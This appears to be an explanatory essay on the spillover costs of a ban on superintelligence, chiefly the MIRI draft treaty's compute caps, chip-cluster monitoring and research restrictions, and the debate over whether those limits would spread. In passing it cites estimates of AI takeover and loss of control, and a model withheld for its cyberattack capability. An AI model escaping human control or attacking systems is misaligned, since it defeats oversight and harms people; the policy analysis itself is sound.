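# The side effects of banning advanced AI on computing hardware, research and open science

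## What a ban on advanced AI would restrict

A ban on advanced AI is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence beyond some level of capability. The usual target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can measure a system's abilities before it exists, so such bans restrict the steps used to build one: very large training runs, big collections of AI chips and some kinds of machine-learning research. Gamers, hospitals, climate scientists and open-source programmers use much of the same hardware and many of the same methods. Harm to these groups, which the ban does not target, is called spillover. Supporters and critics of a ban disagree about how large the spillover would be, and much of that disagreement is about how developers make a model and which part of the process the law regulates.

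### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training. They start with random values, run the network on examples (for a language model, stretches of text whose next word it has to predict), measure the error, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous amount of data. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model. If the developer puts the file online for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight.

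Training usually happens in stages. Pre-training sets the model's weights using general data and takes most of the computation. Post-training adjusts the weights so that the model can, for example, follow instructions or handle a specialist task. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, and it doesn't change the weights.

Developers build AI models with chips, data and algorithms. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs for video games, and scientists also use them for simulations. Compute means the computing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each word fragment of training text. By that rule, training a model with 10 billion weights on 17 trillion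 word fragments takes about 10^24 (a trillion trillion) FLOP.

Hardware speed is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. An H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever chips supply it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated what 16 H100s could do. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed, and chips running at half their peak rate. These adjustments cancel out, so the set delivers about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It would perform a total of 10^22 operations (FLOP) in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Both totals also appear in the treaty they drafted.

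### Why a limit on compute leaks

Compute appeals to regulators because they can count it in advance. The chips that provide it are also expensive, specialised and hard to make. NVIDIA designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce those. Regulators can therefore tie a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of operations in a training run or on the chips someone may hold without monitoring, to physical hardware.

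A cap on training compute limits only one of the inputs to AI capability. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations; Scher and colleagues take the historical rate to be about threefold a year. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. At the threefold rate, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP after one year and a third of that after two. Developers could therefore build steadily more capable systems under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP. Methods could also improve sharply with little warning, or researchers could find an approach other than deep learning that needs far fewer chips.

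A regulator could respond by lowering the cap every year, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller sets of chips, and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They propose restricting the research itself, which they describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. Sparing the owners of small computers therefore means putting more of the burden on scientists, because the more freely researchers may improve algorithms, the smaller the computers that hardware controls have to cover.

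### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal on paper is the one by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They published it in November 2025 as a full treaty text with commentary. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Threshold | Rule in the draft |
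|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Training a model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, approved methods only, monitoring |
| Training a model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Post-training, including any further training of models older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Holding AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Consolidation in a declared facility, with inspection and monitoring of use |
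| Research | Work that advances AI toward ASI or undermines verification | Supervision or ban, depending on the topic |

The top threshold of 10^24 FLOP is lower than what developers had already used when it was proposed. By the proposal's count, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using the open-weight models, since thousands have downloaded them and nobody can recall the copies. A separate limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in a week, is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident.

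A set of chips above the 16-H100 limit is a "covered chip cluster". Chips count together if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them (more than 25 gigabits a second between machines), or if they work jointly on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would then check what the chips are used for, because the treaty permits inference on existing models but forbids large-scale training. They would also track new chips from the factory to where they are installed.

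An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern these restrictions, and each member would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. It could reduce side effects by granting explicit exemptions, even above the 10^24 line, for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. It could also add to them, because its Director-General could immediately tighten the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research where delay would be a security risk. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. A cluster limit of 8 H100-equivalents is mentioned as a possible later step. The proposed numbers are based on the algorithms of mid-2025, so a treaty negotiated at the end of 2026 would presumably start with lower ones. The halt could last decades.

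MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, lists the main areas of restricted research: more powerful or efficient AI chips, ways to manufacture them, training spread over many locations, and training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop. Work in these areas would need review by the Technical Body or be prohibited. The treaty explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

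### What is law and what is still a proposal

As of December 2026 the MIRI text binds nobody, and it acknowledged that the political will for it did not exist when it was written. The idea of a ban has nonetheless moved a long way towards the political mainstream. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

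In 2026, part of the industry also began asking for restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Both are calls for pacing, and Amodei opposes a general pause.

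Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported its release on 23 September. The bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Training with 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's cap, would trigger the pause, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. MIRI estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 operations in 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

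The American bill seems narrower than the treaty, at least at first. Sanders and Casar's one-page outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no limit on how many chips a person may own and no list of forbidden research topics. A department with the power to write the rules might add such restrictions later. The bill may never become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that same week that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

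Another proposal, a bill Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Legisletter's bill tracker entry *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would make developers submit systems above 10^26 operations to federal testing. The rules already in force are milder or have another purpose. A California law calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed it up. US export controls restrict the sale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, but they do not limit what American laboratories may train. The MIRI plan depends on an agreement between the US and China, which have so far agreed only to talk. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters, reported plans for a dialogue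 on risks and benefits, with a round of discussions set for November.

### How the costs would reach other people

A ban would affect other computing most directly through its limits on hardware. The MIRI draft counts GPUs as AI chips, along with any other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI, and acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. It expects little effect on other products because today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory. However, the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes in a year, and buyers who want them for other work would then compete for a fixed supply.

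People who rent computing could lose access to it under the ban. Cloud services run on clusters far above the 16-H100 limit, so all their chips would be monitored, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. Universities are closer to the limit, which MIRI itself compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The draft forbids both producing and sharing results on prohibited topics, and the restriction on publication matters most to open science. Some of the listed topics have uses that have little to do with superintelligence. More efficient chips reduce electricity bills, and training across machines in different places appeals to groups that cannot afford a data centre. Developers who release open weights would also face the limits on training.

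A FLOP limit can restrict other sciences because it applies regardless of a model's purpose. A network that predicts protein structures is treated the same as one that writes software if both take the same number of operations, unless the Technical Body has granted a carve-out. The chip rules also cover machines whose main work is not AI. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, which includes those that run climate models.

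Enforcing these rules could affect people who own no unusual hardware and publish nothing. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find chips by combining sales records, power-consumption data, intelligence gathering and whistleblower reports, and make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above a single H100-equivalent. To check on research, they propose interviewing the scientists able to do it, who they estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands. They accept that a government could abuse such powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule.

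## The case that the side effects are small and worth accepting

Supporters of a ban expect few people outside the AI industry to notice it. They also argue that much larger side effects would be worth accepting to avoid human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues turned that demand into a draft treaty. Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban largely on national security grounds.

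### What supporters expect people to lose

Yudkowsky and Soares think most people wouldn't feel a ban. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that hardly anyone keeps dozens of top-end AI chips in a garage. People could keep using ChatGPT, though it would change less often, and the self-driving car industry could continue. They favour exemptions for medical AI if it has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". Which other uses of chips could continue would depend on how well inspectors can tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. Aaron Scher acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that this is difficult.

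Scher and colleagues designed parts of their draft treaty to limit its side effects. It leaves the world's AI chips running under inspection because people benefit from them. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them would be a stronger safeguard, since a country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They think moving a small cluster into a larger data centre is a tolerable burden, since cloud customers already work remotely. They are "hopeful" that the research restrictions can be fairly narrow and do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if they must be somewhat broad within it, but they don't estimate that damage.

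ControlAI asks for a "surgical" AI bill in its *Campaign Statement*. Two of its writers, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* against a US-only ban on new data centres. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as compute and today's AI systems, and accept that giving up the precursors would harm science and the economy, for example in biology, mathematics and software development. Yet they also want international agreements to regulate and monitor precursors, and they suggest sanctions against countries that automate too much of their economy. Such enforcement would affect far more than the companies trying to build superintelligence.

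Scher and colleagues, who support a ban, concede that the world would forgo beneficial AI, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, the United States would lose its lead in AI, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition.

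Yudkowsky and Soares believe that governments regulate most technology too much, so they are hard to dismiss as enemies of technology. They think the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. But this view also weakens their assurance about medicine, because officials would have to approve each medical exemption.

Supporters also argue that an early ban would have smaller side effects than a late one. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the data centres behind the most powerful AI now use as much electricity as small cities and show up on satellite images. Miotti expects algorithms and chips to improve, which could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments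 will have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive.

That second concern has become more pressing since August 2025, when they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Their promise that people could keep using those models relies on that judgement. Miotti reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Governments negotiating a treaty now would have to decide whether models that strong may keep running, and who may use them.

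### The argument from stakes

Scher and colleagues start from a risk of about 10% that future AI causes human extinction, a figure they take from collections of expert opinion. That estimate is low by the standards of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect extinction. It is also disputed. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, treats runaway AI as a theme from science fiction.

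Scher and colleagues argue that no government would accept a 10% risk of extinction from anything else. They say the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), published by the think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne writes that some scientists feared the first atomic test in 1945 might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead only after calculating that this was extremely unlikely, and nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

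Written as an inequality, the argument is that governments should accept a ban if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without a ban, r is the share of that probability the ban removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the total cost of the ban, including its spillover. If p is 10% and L is the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, leaving out future generations, a ban that halves the risk (r = 0.5) saves on average 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 billion = 400 million lives. The other rows below use the same calculation.

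| Share of the risk removed (r) | Remaining risk of extinction | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 800 million |
| 50% | 5% | 400 million |
| 10% | 9% | 80 million |
| 1% | 9.9% | 8 million |
| 0% | 10% | None |

More expensive graphics cards and cancelled research projects look small beside most of these numbers, but delays to medicine might not. About 60 million people die each year, and the halt could last decades. As an illustration, if a ban held back treatments that would have prevented one death in twenty, 60 million more people would die over 20 years. A ban that removed 10% of the risk would still do more good than harm, but one that removed 1% would do far more harm than good. The argument therefore depends heavily on the medical exemptions and on r.

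Nobody knows r. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they name covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as ways it could fail. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Many of the side effects would occur in either case, because chip owners and scientists would have to obey the rules even if a secret project ignored them.

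Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident about the research ban, and guess in *Why a research ban?* that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people. They give no data for this. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000, so 0.1% of attendees would be about 70 people. Police and intelligence agencies would have to find them, and a single important discovery could weaken the ban.

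A delay also removes risk only if people use the time to make superintelligence safe or find another way out. Yudkowsky and Soares say in the website's answers on *Chapter 13* that a monitoring regime cannot last forever.

### Why they want low limits

Nobody knows how big a data centre has to be before it becomes dangerous, so any limit on chips may be wrong. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that setting the limit too low would slow a few people's progress on interesting projects, whereas setting it too high would lead to everyone dying. They suggest a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person and admit that "something would be lost". Nine of these chips would cost at least $270,000, so they expect the limit to affect few people.

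Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. They set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, below the level they expect to be dangerous with mid-2025 algorithms, to leave a margin for better methods.

This asymmetry is a good reason to err on the strict side, but it sets no limit on how strict to be. A lower limit is worth having whenever the extra reduction in risk, multiplied by L, exceeds the extra cost. With 8 billion lives at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Anyone who thinks that lowering the limit from eight chips to four would achieve this should favor the lower limit, and similar reasoning leads from four chips to one and then to restricting gaming PCs.

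In practice the supporters propose a much looser limit, partly because inspectors couldn't enforce a stricter one. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they set their limit at 16 H100s partly for that reason. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, notes that 16 is twice the number the book describes as clearly safe, and calls many of its figures guesses. If inspectors became better at finding small clusters, one reason for exempting their owners would disappear.

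The asymmetry also depends on excessive strictness doing little harm. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would make permanent worldwide tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe, more likely. If so, too much strictness and too little could both be disastrous, though Scher and colleagues think the race itself poses the greater risk of tyranny.

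### Claims of fact and judgements of value

Much of the supporters' case consists of claims that evidence could support or refute. They say that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, that inspectors can easily distinguish AI chips from other chips, that officials can keep research restrictions narrow, and that medical research can continue without progress towards superintelligence. If these claims are wrong, the side effects are larger than supporters think. Evidence could also test their claim that society is "mostly not clamoring" for smarter AI, but they cite no survey.

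Other parts of the case are value judgements. People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether a 10% risk of extinction justifies definite losses now, or whether governments may impose those losses on people who consider the risk imaginary. The statement that a low limit would hamper "a few people" combines a factual claim about how many people it would affect with a moral judgement about how much their lost projects should count.

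### Can a large enough loss justify anything?

The main objection to reasoning from very large losses is that almost any harm passes the test once L is big enough. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who concluded that, from a utilitarian point of view, delaying new technology by over 10 million years might be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. With stakes that large, harm to scientists and computer owners could never outweigh the case for a ban. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over.

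One reply is that a 10% chance is far from minute. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000, but get confused at around one in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that societies also guard against risks of about one in a million. Supporters don't need to count trillions of future people either, since the table above includes only those alive today.

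However, Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the case for an action depends on the probability that it prevents the catastrophe, not just on how high the risk is. In the inequality, this probability is p × r. A ban that removed a tenth of a 10% risk of extinction would have a one in 100 chance of preventing it, which is well within the range people can reason about.

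Individual restrictions are harder to defend in this way. Nobody can estimate the probability that cutting the cluster limit from 16 chips to 8, or forbidding one line of work on efficient hardware, would change the outcome, so the case for doing so depends almost entirely on the size of L. Supporters can answer with an example from *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. A single building inspection hardly changes the chance of a collapse, yet people praise thorough inspectors. That answer is fair up to a point, but engineers can check their rules against a long record of past failures, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. For many of the restrictions, it is therefore easier to estimate the harm to bystanders than the benefit.

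## The case that the restrictions would spread

Opponents of a ban expect a law that targets a few AI companies to reach more hardware, research and people over time. Some also think the powers needed to enforce it could themselves cause a catastrophe. A prominent critic is Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025.

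### Why Ball expects a regulator to grow

In November 2025 Ball debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, over the institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Liron Shapira moderated, and the transcript appears in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want. He gave the example of an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science, and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers Tegmark fears. He thought lawmakers would in practice end up drawing the line between model generations, for example by allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7.

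Ball also doubts that a regulator would consider only extinction risk. If the Supreme Court were asked whether a useful new model was likely to take over the world, he expects all nine justices would say no. But if a panel that included union representatives were asked whether the same model might harm the economy, the panel could block it for displacing workers. Industries that feel threatened by AI could then use the regulator "as a cudgel" against new technology.

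Tegmark agreed that this could happen. The people who signed his institute's statement had given him quite different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. This is some evidence for Ball's prediction, since a coalition with several aims is likely to want a regulator that pursues more than one of them.

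Ball gives drug approval as an example of a rule that outlasted its assumptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on trials that measure average effects in large groups. This method works poorly for personalised treatments, but the people who run the trials have an interest in keeping the system. Ball told the 80,000 Hours podcast that early AI rules could likewise lock in a bad arrangement and bring about the world they were meant to prevent. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised him as expecting limits on training compute to age poorly.

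Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), said in September 2026 that the Sanders and Casar bill would sacrifice medical and economic progress because of largely speculative risks, and would give China a strategic advantage. These objections are to the ban as written, so they would apply even if its limits never changed. The objection about China is much weaker against a treaty that also binds China.

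### The expansion argument step by step

The argument that limits would spread to ordinary computers has four steps:

1. Methods improve, so a fixed cap allows increasingly capable AI.
2. Companies sell, and buyers assemble, hardware just below the limit.
3. Regulators respond by lowering the limit or widening the definition of what it covers.
4. More ordinary devices and people fall under the rules.

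The first step is simple arithmetic if methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, a regulator who wanted constant protection would have to cut every limit to a third each year. Starting from the numbers in the MIRI draft, that gives:

| Years after the start | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) | Cap on a training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10^24 |
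| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

The cluster limit would fall below a single H100 during the third year. Soon after the fourth year, the threshold for the outright ban on training would fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft now does not restrict hobbyists. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. Another advance of that size would shrink the safe cluster from 16 chips to about two.

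The research ban is meant to prevent algorithmic progress from forcing the limits lower. If it stopped that progress completely, the limits could stay fixed. If it only slowed progress to 20% a year, the cluster limit would still have to fall to one H100 after about 15 years, and the halt could last for decades.

The second step is a plausible prediction about business, because a product just under a legal limit is easier to sell. The MIRI draft partly guards against this. Its limit applies to the total capacity of a cluster, so weaker chips are still covered if someone puts enough of them together, and it bars owners from splitting up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid the rules. The expansion argument doesn't need this step, since better methods alone would make the limit obsolete.

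The political prediction that regulators would then widen the rules is the least certain part of the argument. They could instead accept more risk or put more pressure on researchers. Scher and colleagues, who oppose monitoring consumer computers, estimate that authorities could register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 would take until the second year, although the treaty's deadline for all of them is 120 days, and the estimate for single H100s is "never".

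Better technology could remove that practical barrier. The draft has the Technical Body lead work on better monitoring tools, and its list of possible methods includes mechanisms built into chips that could switch them off remotely. Scher and colleagues also suggest bundling tracking software with essential security updates so that owners have a reason to install it. People who believe owners should have the final say over their hardware would object to this at any limit. The technology would also make a lower limit much cheaper to enforce, because chips that report their location and use need fewer inspectors. But the same mechanisms could let owners keep their chips on site instead of moving them to a monitored data centre.

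The last step follows logically, because the rules cover any device that can do more than the limit allows. Consumer hardware also gets closer to the limit as it gets faster. But a modest tightening could still leave the limit far above what most consumer devices can do. Lowering it from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would affect small laboratories and a few wealthy hobbyists, but nobody with an ordinary gaming PC.

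### What the MIRI draft lets officials change

The draft treaty gives critics some support, because it allows the tightening they predict. The Director-General can tighten the chip, training and research limits for thirty days if "inaction poses a security risk", a phrase the draft does not define. A longer change needs the Executive Council's approval, which at first means the approval of both the United States and China.

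That is a real safeguard for the two governments, since neither could impose a lasting change on the other, but it protects everyone else less. The text does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31, although either government could veto it. Only governments may use the treaty's dispute procedure. Scientists can ask officials to clarify or move a research boundary, but the draft has no equivalent for chip owners.

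Even thirty days could cause trouble. If the Director-General cut the cluster limit from 16 to 8, a university group with 12 H100s would own a covered cluster. The draft specifies no grace period like the initial 120 days for owners affected by a later change.

Scher and colleagues also expect some lasting changes. Besides a possible cluster limit of 8, they foresee updates to the list of restricted research, for example to cover work on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently. They would keep open the option of restricting brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if those fields seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments could also extend the monitoring of researchers to semiconductor engineers if they were willing to pay for it. The drafters themselves therefore expect the rules to widen, but how far is still a guess, because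 they tie each change to a specific danger.

The procedure also slightly favours tightening. Permanently loosening or tightening a limit requires both governments, but a single official can tighten it for a month. The drafters warn that overzealous officials could "impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little-to-no benefit", and give this as a reason for careful review of major amendments. Changes to the details of categories and restrictions go through a faster process. Bystanders would be better served if those details got the more careful review, since they decide whether the treaty affects them.

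### Could the controls cause a catastrophe?

A separate objection is that severe controls could be as dangerous as the AI they are meant to stop. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that whoever controlled the world's computing power could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, and that this might be worse than extinction. The author specializes in AI workloads, played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, and still supports some of those controls, along with rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

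Supporters of a ban often compare AI chips with uranium. thedavidsj replies that inspectors can follow uranium to a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity, but would have to look at what people do with AI chips because the chips are general-purpose tools. After months of searching for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one.

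Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables between chips could prevent large-scale training without anyone reading a user's data, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than inference does. Slow cables would not be enough if the treaty also had to control inference.

Some people who are open to restrictions also worry about concentrated power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to slow AI down. He warns that many international slowdowns would centralise AI development or give ground to authoritarian governments, and that some could do more harm than good. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, and adds that companies slowing down on their own create much less pressure to centralise power.

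This objection changes the calculation in the argument from stakes. Let q be the probability that the ban itself causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction. The condition for accepting the ban becomes

(p × r − q) × L > C

If the risk without a ban (p) is 10% and the ban removes half of it (r = 0.5), the danger the ban adds (q) has to be below 5% for the ban to do any good. If the ban removes only a tenth of the risk, q has to be below 1%. thedavidsj thinks the added danger is probably larger than the danger removed, but gives no figures. Scher and colleagues expect the opposite, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. If they are right, a ban would reduce the risk of tyranny overall, and q would be negative.

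Much therefore depends on p. In the debate, Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation. If p is as low as Ball's figure, even a tiny risk from enforcement would outweigh the benefit. Ball later wrote that he had made his number up on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast episode that rebroadcast the debate. In *2023*, an essay from 2026, he writes that he doubts intelligence alone is enough to take over the world, because knowledge also comes from slow experiments and from skills nobody has written down. He would support a ban if he thought an AI could master molecular nanotechnology almost overnight. The expansion argument doesn't depend on any of this, so someone who shares Tegmark's fears could accept every step of it.

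Enforcement could also start a war. The MIRI draft would let governments sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, including in countries that never joined the treaty. It calls such attacks a last resort, requires them to be proportionate and forbids annexation. Only members agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

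Browne answers that no state gains from a technology nobody can control, so a prohibition should be in every government's interest. Carlsmith illustrates when this holds with a country that faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. As long as the rival waits, rushing ahead adds 40 percentage points of risk, so waiting can be the better choice even without any threat of force. A government that considers the danger imaginary may go ahead anyway, and that is when other countries might start bombing.

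### How far existing legal lines answer the argument

Legal limits are often arbitrary but work well enough. Tegmark pointed out that people agreed to ban child pornography before experts had settled definitions such as the age at which childhood ends. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These examples are a good reply to the objection that superintelligence is too vague to ban.

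Limits on nuclear tests are a poor precedent for a cap on AI training compute, because AI methods keep improving. A cap of 150 kilotons limits the size of the explosion, whatever the bomb's design, but a cap in FLOP limits only the number of operations used to train a model. The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year.

Tegmark would avoid this by regulating outcomes. Companies would have to show that a system was very unlikely to help terrorists make biological weapons or to overthrow the government, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Such a rule would not weaken as algorithms improved, and it would not require limits on private chips. But Ball replied that aviation regulators check specific claims about parts such as turbine blades, and that it is hard to identify equivalent claims for a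 system that can do almost anything. The regulator would need broad discretion, which again raises the worry that its remit would grow. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who signed the call for a ban, conceded that turning the call into effective policy would not be easy.

Rules against evasion are a better way to deal with hardware built just under the limit. Such rules are common in law, and the MIRI draft contains several. Past treaties also suggest that limits need not spread. Governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, or formally amended the Outer Space Treaty. However, those treaties are hard to change, while the MIRI draft makes its limits easy to adjust because AI develops so quickly.

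Lawmakers could protect ordinary owners by exempting every device below a fixed capacity and allowing only a full amendment to remove the exemption. The MIRI draft has no such guarantee. Adding one would keep the restrictions from reaching home computers, but if methods kept improving, people could eventually use exempt computers to build the AI the treaty forbids.

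## Proposals for narrower restrictions

Several people who want to restrain AI have tried to write rules that apply to the largest developers and leave ordinary computing and most science alone. Some proposals would track the chips in big data centres, some would build controls into the chips, and others would regulate only frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. Most of these proposals would restrict open research less than the MIRI draft would, though ControlAI's may not.

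### Plan A

The most detailed alternative is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They published it in July 2026 through the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the forecast *AI 2027*. Larsen, the lead author, used to do safety research at MIRI, according to the AI Futures Project. *Plan A* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. It puts the chance that governments will follow the plan at only 3 to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a close reading by Hamamoto (2026).

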